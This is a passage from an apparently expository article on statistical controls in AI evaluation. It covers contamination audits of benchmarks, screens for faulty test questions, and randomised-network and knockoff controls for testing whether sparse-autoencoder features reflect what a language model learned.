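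The majority of annotators agreed with the judge on 34 of the 39 pairs where the judge was consistent and the annotators reached a clear majority. But agreement among the annotators was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so human verdicts are a less reliable reference than the first result may suggest. The hidden controls avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer from how they built each pair.

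### Rewritten questions as a test for contamination

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions or close variants of them, a problem known as contamination. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, so a common test compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions. This assumes that a model that memorised the published wording will do better on it.

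Rewriting can also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis in which models without known contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark. Their method, CleanScore, uses negative controls to estimate how much rewriting lowers scores when memorization isn't involved.

Each published question gets two new versions with the same numbers, facts and answer. For each question, the auditor calculates

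advantage = score on the original − average score on the two new versions,

and averages the results over all the questions. This average has two components:

observed advantage = effect of exposure + ordinary effect of rewriting.

Opoku and Banahene estimated the second component by creating questions that had never been public. They wrote a first version of each question in the style of the benchmark, then rewrote it twice under the same rules. No model can have memorised these questions, so any advantage for the first version must come from the rewriting or from chance.

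The ordinary effect may differ between the control questions and the real ones. CleanScore therefore includes an allowance for mismatch, which is the largest difference between the two effects that the auditor considers plausible. The interval for the effect of exposure runs from

lowest observed advantage − highest control advantage − allowance

to

highest observed advantage − lowest control advantage + allowance.

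Suppose the observed advantage is between 2 and 10 points, the control advantage is between −3 and 5, and the allowance is 2 points. The effect of exposure is then between −5 and 15 points. The published wording clearly has an advantage, but rewriting alone could explain it. The allowance is a judgment that cannot be confirmed from the data, so Opoku and Banahene report results for several allowances from 0 to 10 points. If the allowance is too small, the interval is unreliable. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points and an allowance of zero, the interval contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time.

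The CleanScore audit tested five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The observed advantages ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points. CleanScore reports contamination only if the intervals for both the observed advantage and the effect of exposure exclude zero, at an allowance of 2 points. None of the ten model-benchmark combinations met this rule.

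The rule has little power, however. It detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of simulated audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. In the same simulations, the interval for the observed advantage alone excluded zero 96% and 100% of the time. The interval for the effect of exposure is much wider because it also includes the uncertainty about the control questions and the allowance for mismatch. The control sets contained only 60 questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC, but enlarging them recovers only part of the lost power. Detection rose to 13% on GSM8K and 36% on ARC with 200 control questions, and to 58% and 87% with 800 audited questions as well. The rule falsely indicated contamination in at most 0.4% of simulated audits with no planted advantage. A claim of contamination under this rule would therefore be strong evidence, but the absence of a claim is very weak evidence against contamination.

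### What planted contamination reveals

These simulations assume that contamination helps a model only with the published wording. To test this, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models from different families on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions, mixed with other material, and held out another 100 questions. Since this training can change a model's general ability, they measured the gain on the questions used in training relative to the change on the held-out ones. They repeated the training four times per model.

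On average, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two would measure only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). A value above 100% means that accuracy rose more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording. This happened with one of the four models, which gained 21 points on the paraphrases and 18 on the leaked wording, so the audit's estimate for that model would have had the wrong sign.

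Comparing accuracy on original and rewritten questions missed even more of the effect of leakage in an experiment with ARC, because the rewritten questions kept the original answer options and a memorised answer helped equally with both. Leaking 100 questions raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 points on the rewritten questions. When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the options, accuracy on the rewritten questions still rose by about 20 points, averaged over four training runs. An audit with such rewrites would have detected somewhat more than half of the effect.

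Planted cases need checking too. In the first ARC attempt, the training text gave the letter of the correct answer, while the scoring method compared the text of the options. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, although the model had learned its training material well. Opoku and Banahene had set in advance a minimum gain that would show the leak had worked, so they discarded the attempt instead of counting it as missed contamination. As a negative control, they also ran the same training without any leaked questions. The apparent gains were between −1 and 2 points, so the training procedure alone does not explain a gain of 49 points.

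The 76% figure may not apply to commercial models. The four GSM8K models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and their training concentrated the leaked material in a short period. A large model's training data might include a question only once among trillions of words. But the experiments show that a model can pass a paraphrase audit even after benefiting greatly from contamination.

### Completing a question from its beginning

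Another common test gives the model the first part of a published question and checks whether it reproduces the rest. The researcher may require an exact match or accept a high word overlap, usually measured by the ROUGE-L score. But a model can complete a question it has never seen if the ending is predictable.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often false positives occur when models are tested on whether they can reproduce the rest of a benchmark problem from its opening part. It tested seven open models, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as negative controls. When the models saw 40% or 60% of each problem, none reproduced the rest exactly. When they saw 80%, exact matches occurred in 8.6% of cases. The overlap test, with a threshold of 0.75, gave false positives in 2.1% of cases at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.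 Some of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but all predate the 2026 edition, and the exact-match rate for the 2026 problems at 80% was still 6.2%. AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after 80% of the text.

The zero rate at 60% is less certain than it looks. Anand calculates an upper limit of 0.9% by treating the 420 combinations of model and problem as independent. If the models tend to complete the same problems, the data are closer to 60 independent cases, and the upper limit would be about 5%.

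In the overlap test, the number of missing words matters more than the percentage of the problem shown. When the test showed 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark of mathematics problems, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand recommends leaving out at least about 15 words, showing no more than 60% of the problem, and writing controls in the same style as the benchmark.

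Other models can provide a control for each problem. If models from several families complete a problem equally well, its ending is probably predictable. After Anand excluded such cases, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 60% fell from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the rates for the five models outside its family fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. This comparison isolates what is specific to one model, but it would hide contamination that all the families share.

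The test can also miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. A reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it did so for only 2.6%. The later training may have removed the exact recall but left some of the benefit of contamination, although Anand notes that the result does not prove this.

### How precise are screens for faulty questions?

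Contaminated questions can inflate scores, and faulty ones can distort them in either direction. After researchers corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place in one comparison. Experts can't check every question in a large benchmark, so some teams use an automated screen to choose which ones to review.

Truong and colleagues look for questions that strong models tend to get wrong and weak models tend to get right. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well on the rest of it should also do better on each question. The reverse suggests a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grader that rejects correct answers because of their format. On one GSM8K question, for example, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A sound question can also show this pattern if it requires a different skill from the others.

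The team applied the screen to nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the 50 were faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but the paper gives it as the maximum. Chance probably also inflated the figure, since it is the highest of nine rates.

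Precision is hard to interpret without knowing how many faulty questions a random sample would contain. Earlier reviewers marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, which would mean about 4 in a random 50. Truong and colleagues also counted grading errors, and by that standard 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, which would mean about 15 in a random 50. The experts reviewed questions in order of suspicion, so they may have expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged questions, without telling the experts which were which, would measure both the base rate and this bias.

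The team also asked a language model to review those first 100 questions and reports a precision of 98%. That is hard to reconcile with 30 faulty questions, since a single false alarm would lower the precision to 97% at best. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions the model classified correctly.

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to audit agent benchmarks. It uses a language model to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best of five models identified 13 of the issues exactly, and the five together identified 20. The audit cost less than 15 dollars.

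Combining the models also combined their false alarms. They produced 383 findings, including duplicates, of which 111 (29%) matched an expert's issue at least partly. The experts missed some defects, so 29% is not the true precision. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not recorded it. Tu and colleagues examined the 272 unmatched findings and judged 24 to be strong possible inconsistencies, which represented five distinct problems once duplicates were removed. Many of the rest were minor clarifications or scientific choices experts could disagree on, so the precision depends heavily on what counts as a defect.

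## Randomised networks as negative controls for feature searches

Benchmark designers can use an agent that does nothing as a control because it should score zero. The closest equivalent for a feature search is a network that has learned nothing. The researcher randomises the trained network's weights, reruns the whole search and compares the results. If the search is meant to find concepts the network learned in training, anything it finds in the random network is a false positive.

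Whether a hit is a false positive depends on what the researcher claims about it. A random network still receives real text, and different words still produce different activations in it. Suppose a feature in a random network is active only on the word "nature". It is a true positive if the researcher claims that it detects the word, but a false positive if the researcher claims that training produced it.

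### Saliency maps and probes

The control became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' weights with random ones and found that the maps from some methods still looked plausible. A map that hardly changes when the weights do gives little information about what the classifier learned, and may just trace the edges in the picture.

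Researchers use a related control for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy may mean that the network represents parts of speech, or that the probe memorised which words are nouns. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to separate these explanations. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe is 97% accurate on parts of speech and 92% accurate on random labels, memorisation could explain most of its success. Because a control task leaves the network's weights unchanged, it tests the probe but doesn't measure what training contributed.

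Later critics argued that tests with random weights can be biased too. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld wrote in 2021 that some of the verdicts on saliency maps may have reflected the tasks in the 2018 study more than the methods. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily score well on such tests. Pure noise, for example, looks different every time, so it appears highly sensitive to the weights. They also found that when a network is randomised from its last layers downwards, the strongest signals from the earlier layers tend to stay strong, so even a good method's map should change only partly. Ranking methods by how much their output changes is therefore risky.

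### Interpretable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive use of the control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

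| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random weights from before training began | Random, but fixed for each token |
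| Control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token occurs |

The team trained separate autoencoders on the activations of each version, covering every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder had 64 features for each dimension of the activation vector, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. The team then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them automatically.

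To score a feature, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) first read passages that strongly activated the feature and wrote a description of what they had in common. It then saw other passages in which the marked tokens either did or did not activate the feature. Using only the description, it judged which passages were marked correctly. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

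In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. A second scoring method, in which the model picks out passages that contain an activating token, gave similar results, as did several measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low.

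The control shows that the scoring method doesn't reward every description. When the embeddings changed at random, the features had no stable connection to the text, and their descriptions failed. The descriptions of features in the randomised networks therefore captured real patterns.

The randomisation method also matters. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 networks did, probably because their weights were similar in size to the trained network's. A method that separates a trained network only from its step-0 version may be detecting weight size.

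One likely reason for the overlap is that text already has the structure an autoencoder looks for. Any particular word or subject is absent from most passages, so a few active units can describe each one. Suppose a token's activations really are a weighted sum of a few directions. If a random matrix W multiplies them, the result is

W × activations = strength₁ × (W × direction₁) + strength₂ × (W × direction₂) + …

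The directions are new, but the strengths are the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. Real networks also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In small simulations, a random network with such steps made even unstructured inputs easier to describe with few active units. Heap and colleagues left open whether random networks mainly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

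### What the average score misses

Features from the trained and randomised networks scored alike but differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as entropy, which is zero for a feature that is active on a single token and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise.

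Features that respond to one token are easy to describe and predict, which can make very different sets of features look equally good. Suppose that 80% of a random network's features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, and the rest are incoherent and score 0.60, for an average of 0.88. A trained network would have the same average if 30% of its features responded to single tokens and scored 0.95, and the other 70% were abstract and scored 0.85.

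Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, however, because the control's features had consistently high entropy despite having no stable connection to the text. A researcher looking for abstract features would need ones whose activity is spread over many tokens and can still be predicted from a description.

In an earlier study, from 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and on a version with random weights, and could distinguish the two by their interpretability scores. Many features of the random version responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. This is compatible with the newer result, since Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random networks in small models.

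Autoencoders also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language, where a rare word often corresponds directly to a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not appear as a rare, distinct signal in the input. If so, random weights are a more discriminating control when the input does not already contain the concept.

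Researchers who work with autoencoders made similar points in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the finding. One participant attributed the similar scores to single-token features and noted that all three sampled features they had looked at from the random networks were of this type. A researcher quoted in the thread blamed the evaluation method and would bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse. This is only an opinion, but the entropy results also suggest that it is right. Heap and colleagues do not dispute it, and claim only that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

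### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders on a normal language model but prevented some parts from learning. Comparing these with fully trained autoencoders measures what training the autoencoder adds.

Three baselines keep part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps its initial random direction, while the encoder learns freely when to activate it. In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts tend to activate each feature, and training changes only the activation threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at or above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical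 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The baselines score about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts from a feature's description whether a passage activates it. The probing score measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. The editing score measures success at changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there.

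These figures come from more than one baseline. The table shows averages over three training runs for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
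| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one. Choosing the best baseline separately for each test makes the baselines look better, much as publishing only the best of several model variants makes a developer's results look better.

Each editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a poor result. On a later layer of the same model, every autoencoder, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished between them.

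Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three training runs per autoencoder, the tests have little power, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal. "Match" is too strong a word for these results, which better support the paper's more modest conclusion that a good score does not prove that features are meaningful.

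The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that stays within the limit of 0.8 can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. The baseline can therefore learn a great deal. But most of the performance on these tests does not seem to require much freedom in the directions. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a new target, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

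The frozen encoder is the fairest control for interpretability. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a control that randomises only the decoder leaves the relevant part trained. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so the score does distinguish the two. Judging a method by its best examples can still mislead, because even a random encoder yields some presentable features among tens of thousands.

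Part of the overlap may come from noise in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times with a standard version of the one-feature probing test and found that two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The headline probing gap of 0.03 is below that threshold, although averaging over three runs makes it somewhat more informative than a single comparison. Two other standard tests in the suite had a worse problem. Their scores could fall while the autoencoder trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. The most reliable test was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

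Better measures can distinguish trained autoencoders from random controls. In experiments with images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Its new scores, which include measures of how well features match annotated concepts, were much lower for both controls, while the older measures it tested did not clearly separate all three.

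### How many planted features do autoencoders find?

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on the data, each with the right number of features, and counted a direction as recovered if any feature had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

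When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It allows a fixed number of active features on every example, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

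In a more realistic version, some directions were active in 6% of examples and others in only about one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without finding the rest.

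This result matters when a search finds no feature for a concept, because a concept that seldom appears in the training text, as some dangerous behaviours might, would fall in the part of the range that the autoencoders missed. The exact percentages may not hold for real networks, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike real concepts. TopK's advantage did not hold on real activations, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other types.

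### Testing against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the comparison with a random network into a formal significance test. Its opening demonstration uses BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers recorded activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and calculated the main directions of variation at each layer. Some of these directions correlated with sentiment at a significance threshold of 0.05. Like the activity in the dead salmon, these correlations would probably disappear after correction for multiple tests.

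A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and a correction would not remove this effect. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the average over a sentence contains information about which words are in it. A probe can learn from labelled examples that "excellent" usually means a favourable review, even though the network has learned nothing.

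The proposed test calculates a p-value using randomised networks as negative controls. The paper applies it to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property | Trained model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer differs significantly |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Location of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers are clearly better |

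For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT scored far above chance, so the usual comparison with chance would have counted them all as successes. The trained network did not differ significantly from the random networks, but training may still have helped. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample of sentences might have shown it to be significant.

The experiment with places kept the learned embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. A probe after the random layers predicted about 38%, and one after the trained layers did slightly better than that. In the final layers, the trained network's advantage was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. Most of the geographical information was therefore available from the embeddings, but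 the trained layers preserved and organised it better than random ones.

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. That is low enough for a test of one layer but not for a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers, which requires 0.0042. To claim an effect in one particular layer after searching all 12, a researcher would need at least 239 random networks, or could compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one.

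### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can draw a more specific conclusion by making a smaller change than randomising the whole network. Which change they make depends on the alternative explanation they want to exclude.

| What the researcher randomises or changes | What stays the same | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and input text | Did training contribute to the result? |
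| All weights except the embeddings | Learned representation of each token | Did the later layers add anything? |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on that block? |
| The amount of training | Architecture and starting weights | Did the later part of training contribute? |
| Orientation of the activations | Distances and angles between them | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
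| Labels | The trained network and the texts | Can the method fit labels that mean nothing? |
| Embeddings, anew at each occurrence | Trained weights above them | Does the method need a stable link to the text? |
| Part of the autoencoder | The trained language model | Did training that part contribute? |

Some of these controls cannot test some methods. For example, rotating all the activations together barely changes the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn weights rotated in the same way. An identical score after rotation is therefore not evidence about the network. But the same rotation is a demanding control for a claim about a single neuron, because it mixes every neuron with the others.

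Several of the controls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotating activations, shuffling labels or randomising one block requires no retraining of the language model. The paper recommends that researchers state which control they used and why, because a weak control is easy to outperform.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation can beat a random network and still not be the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small system in which two internal units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals X.

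A researcher sets units to 0 to find which part of the system produces the output. The output still equals X with B at 0, which suggests that A is the mechanism, but it also equals X with A at 0, which suggests that B is. An explanation that includes both units fits too. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out this last one, even though it is correct, and doesn't decide between the other two, which are equally simple.

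A different experiment distinguishes the three explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1. The explanation that mentions only B is wrong because it predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only A in the same way. Comparing the system with a random one could not have distinguished the explanations, because all three would beat the random system. In a large network, the researcher usually does not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

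Some researchers object to the paper's programme because they would rather develop better methods than add statistical tests. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity to memorise, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Others believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. The paper does not reject this view, but notes that its supporters also need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but this does not decide between A and B.

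Another group treats explanations as descriptive statistics, not causal claims. This works for a statement such as "this feature is active on legal text", but not for one about what the feature does inside the network.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper answers that a test of usefulness without a control can still produce false findings. This objection holds if the researcher attributes the success to something the network learned. But if someone only wants to filter spam, and a feature from a random network does that well on new messages, there is no false positive.

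The paper exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses. This exemption suits a large feature search if the researcher treats the hits as hypotheses and tests them before making claims.

### What a failed control means

When a trained and a random network get the same score, even a high score is not evidence that the trained network learned the property. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Researchers should then report the difference from the random network instead of the difference from chance. For example, if chance is 0.5 and the random network scores 0.87, an interpretability score of 0.88 for the trained network should be reported as a difference of 0.01, not 0.38.

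The method that produced the features may still be sound, because an autoencoder that finds single-token features in a random network has described that network correctly. The error is presenting those features as products of training. A different score, or a rule that excludes single-token features, may distinguish the trained network from the random one. Researchers who revise the score until it does should confirm the result on models they did not use for the revision.

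If a trained network's features score no better on average than a random network's, that is very little evidence about any single feature. A feature that tracks an abstract concept across many words may still have no counterpart in the random network. Researchers can estimate how common such counterparts are by applying the same selection rule to both networks. Suppose that 40 of 100 features from the trained network score above 0.9 and are active on many different tokens, and that 10 of 100 from the random network do the same. If the trained network has no more features of the kind that requires no training than the random network does, they could make up to about a quarter of the 40 selected features.

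To test one particular feature, the researcher can repeat the search that found it on 99 random networks and keep the best hit from each. If none does as well as the original, the p-value is 0.01, which already accounts for the original having been picked as the best of thousands of features. The test takes a lot of computing time because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train an autoencoder on a 2-billion-parameter model, so 99 would take about 1,200 hours. The researcher could reuse the same 99 autoencoders in later searches for other concepts in that model.

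## Confirming that a feature does what its label says

A feature that outscores every random network probably owes something to training, but its label may still be wrong. One example is feature 8905 in the autoencoder for Pythia-70M, the top result of Enkhbayar's search for sentiment features. It is active on 74% of the film-review sentences, and Enkhbayar suggests that it encodes a broad pattern of sentiment. Confirming this label takes four tests. A researcher can start with the tests that need the fewest resources and run the others only on features that pass.

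| Test | What the researcher does | Main cost | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compares each feature with an artificial copy | One recording of activations and one regression | The feature carries information about the labels in this dataset |
| Surface cue | Adds a suspected cue to unrelated text and removes it from relevant text | New texts for every feature | The feature follows the concept rather than the cues tested |
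| Intervention | Alters the feature and measures the output | Repeated runs of the model for every feature | The feature influences this output under these conditions |
| Known answers | Applies the method where the right answer is known | Finding or building such cases | The method can find properties of this kind |

The known-answer test checks the method instead of an individual feature, so researchers can reuse one set of cases across many searches. Of the four tests, Enkhbayar ran only the chance test for feature 8905.

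### Comparing each feature with an artificial copy

Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs, which Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Panning for Gold*. The method selects variables that carry information about an outcome while keeping the false discovery rate below a chosen level. A variable is null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known.

This standard is stricter than correlation. A feature for exclamation marks may correlate with favourable reviews only because it tends to be active alongside a feature for praise. In that case it is null, and a good test should reject it. The definition is awkward for autoencoders, which sometimes split one concept among several similar features. If two features always have the same strength, neither adds information beyond the other, so both are null even if they track sentiment perfectly.

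The method builds an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature. Shuffling a feature's values among the sentences would be too crude, because the copy would lose the feature's relation to all the others. The feature for exclamation marks could then beat its copy without carrying any information of its own. A knockoff has to meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
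- The copies contain no information about the labels beyond what the original features contain. Building the copies without looking at the labels guarantees this.

The researcher then fits one model that predicts the labels from the features and copies together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. Each feature receives the statistic

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|.

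A null feature and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a large negative W therefore indicates how many null features have an equally large positive one. For a false discovery rate of q, the threshold is the smallest t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Every feature with a W of at least t is a hit. Enkhbayar set q at 0.1 and obtained a threshold of 0.158, which 129 features reached. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1. Even if no feature has a W of −t or lower, the ratio cannot fall to 0.1 with fewer than ten hits, so the procedure returns either at least ten features or none.

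Feature 8905 had the highest W of the 512 features, at 1.553, and the lowest was −0.445. A null feature would be as likely to reach −1.553 as 1.553, so the evidence for feature 8905 is much stronger than the evidence for a feature just above the threshold.

Knockoffs do not require p-values, which can be badly wrong when a regression has many variables. Candès and colleagues simulated ordinary logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables. The p-value of a variable with no effect fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the simulations, and below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3%.

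To test one feature, a researcher can use a related method from the same paper, the conditional randomisation test. It redraws that feature's values many times, given the values of the other features, and recalculates the feature's importance each time. This gives a p-value for that feature, whereas knockoffs control an error rate for the whole list. Feature 8905 ranked first among 512, so its p-value would need a correction for 512 tests, which requires at least 10,239 redraws under Bonferroni.

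### How far to trust the 129 features

The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds only if the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which fits autoencoder features poorly because their strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest W, for example, is active on only 5% of the sentences. A copy drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero, so it is not interchangeable with the original. Candès and colleagues found some evidence that knockoffs tolerate an estimated distribution, but they called it preliminary, and a feature that is zero on 95% of the sentences is far from normally distributed.

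Enkhbayar's method of building the copies probably also reduced the search's statistical power. Every copy had the same degree of independence from its original, and Candès and colleagues warn that with many variables this construction makes the copies nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The signs of W also suggest that the search missed some informative features. W was positive for 332 features, so at most 180 were negative. If null features split evenly between the two signs, about 150 features were informative about sentiment, compared with about 116 true hits expected in a list of 129 with a 10% false discovery rate. This estimate also depends on the copies being interchangeable with the originals.

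Enkhbayar interprets the features with the most negative W as actively misleading. The theory doesn't support this, because about half of all null features should have a negative W by chance. Two other supporting figures are also weak evidence. The selected features had a mean W 5.4 times the mean absolute value of W among the rest, but selecting features by a threshold on W ensures a large difference. A classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but it was tested on the same sentences used to train it.

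The search used a single random seed. The copies are random, so another seed would produce a somewhat different list, and a feature that appears on most lists is a safer choice than one that appears on only one. These weaknesses matter little for feature 8905, because its W is far above the noise. But the feature is active on 74% of the sentences, so if half of them are favourable, it must be active on at least 48% of the unfavourable ones. Any information it carries about sentiment must therefore lie partly in how strongly it responds, which sentence length or a few common words could also affect.

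### Does the feature respond to the concept or to a word?

The most extensive test for such cues concerns features that supposedly represent reasoning. To find these features, researchers usually compare ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, and select the features whose activity differs most. But the problem-solving text also contains more words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore".

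In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features from six open models. They took reasoning text from a dataset of difficult mathematics problems and a dataset of general questions, and ordinary text from a large collection of web pages. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

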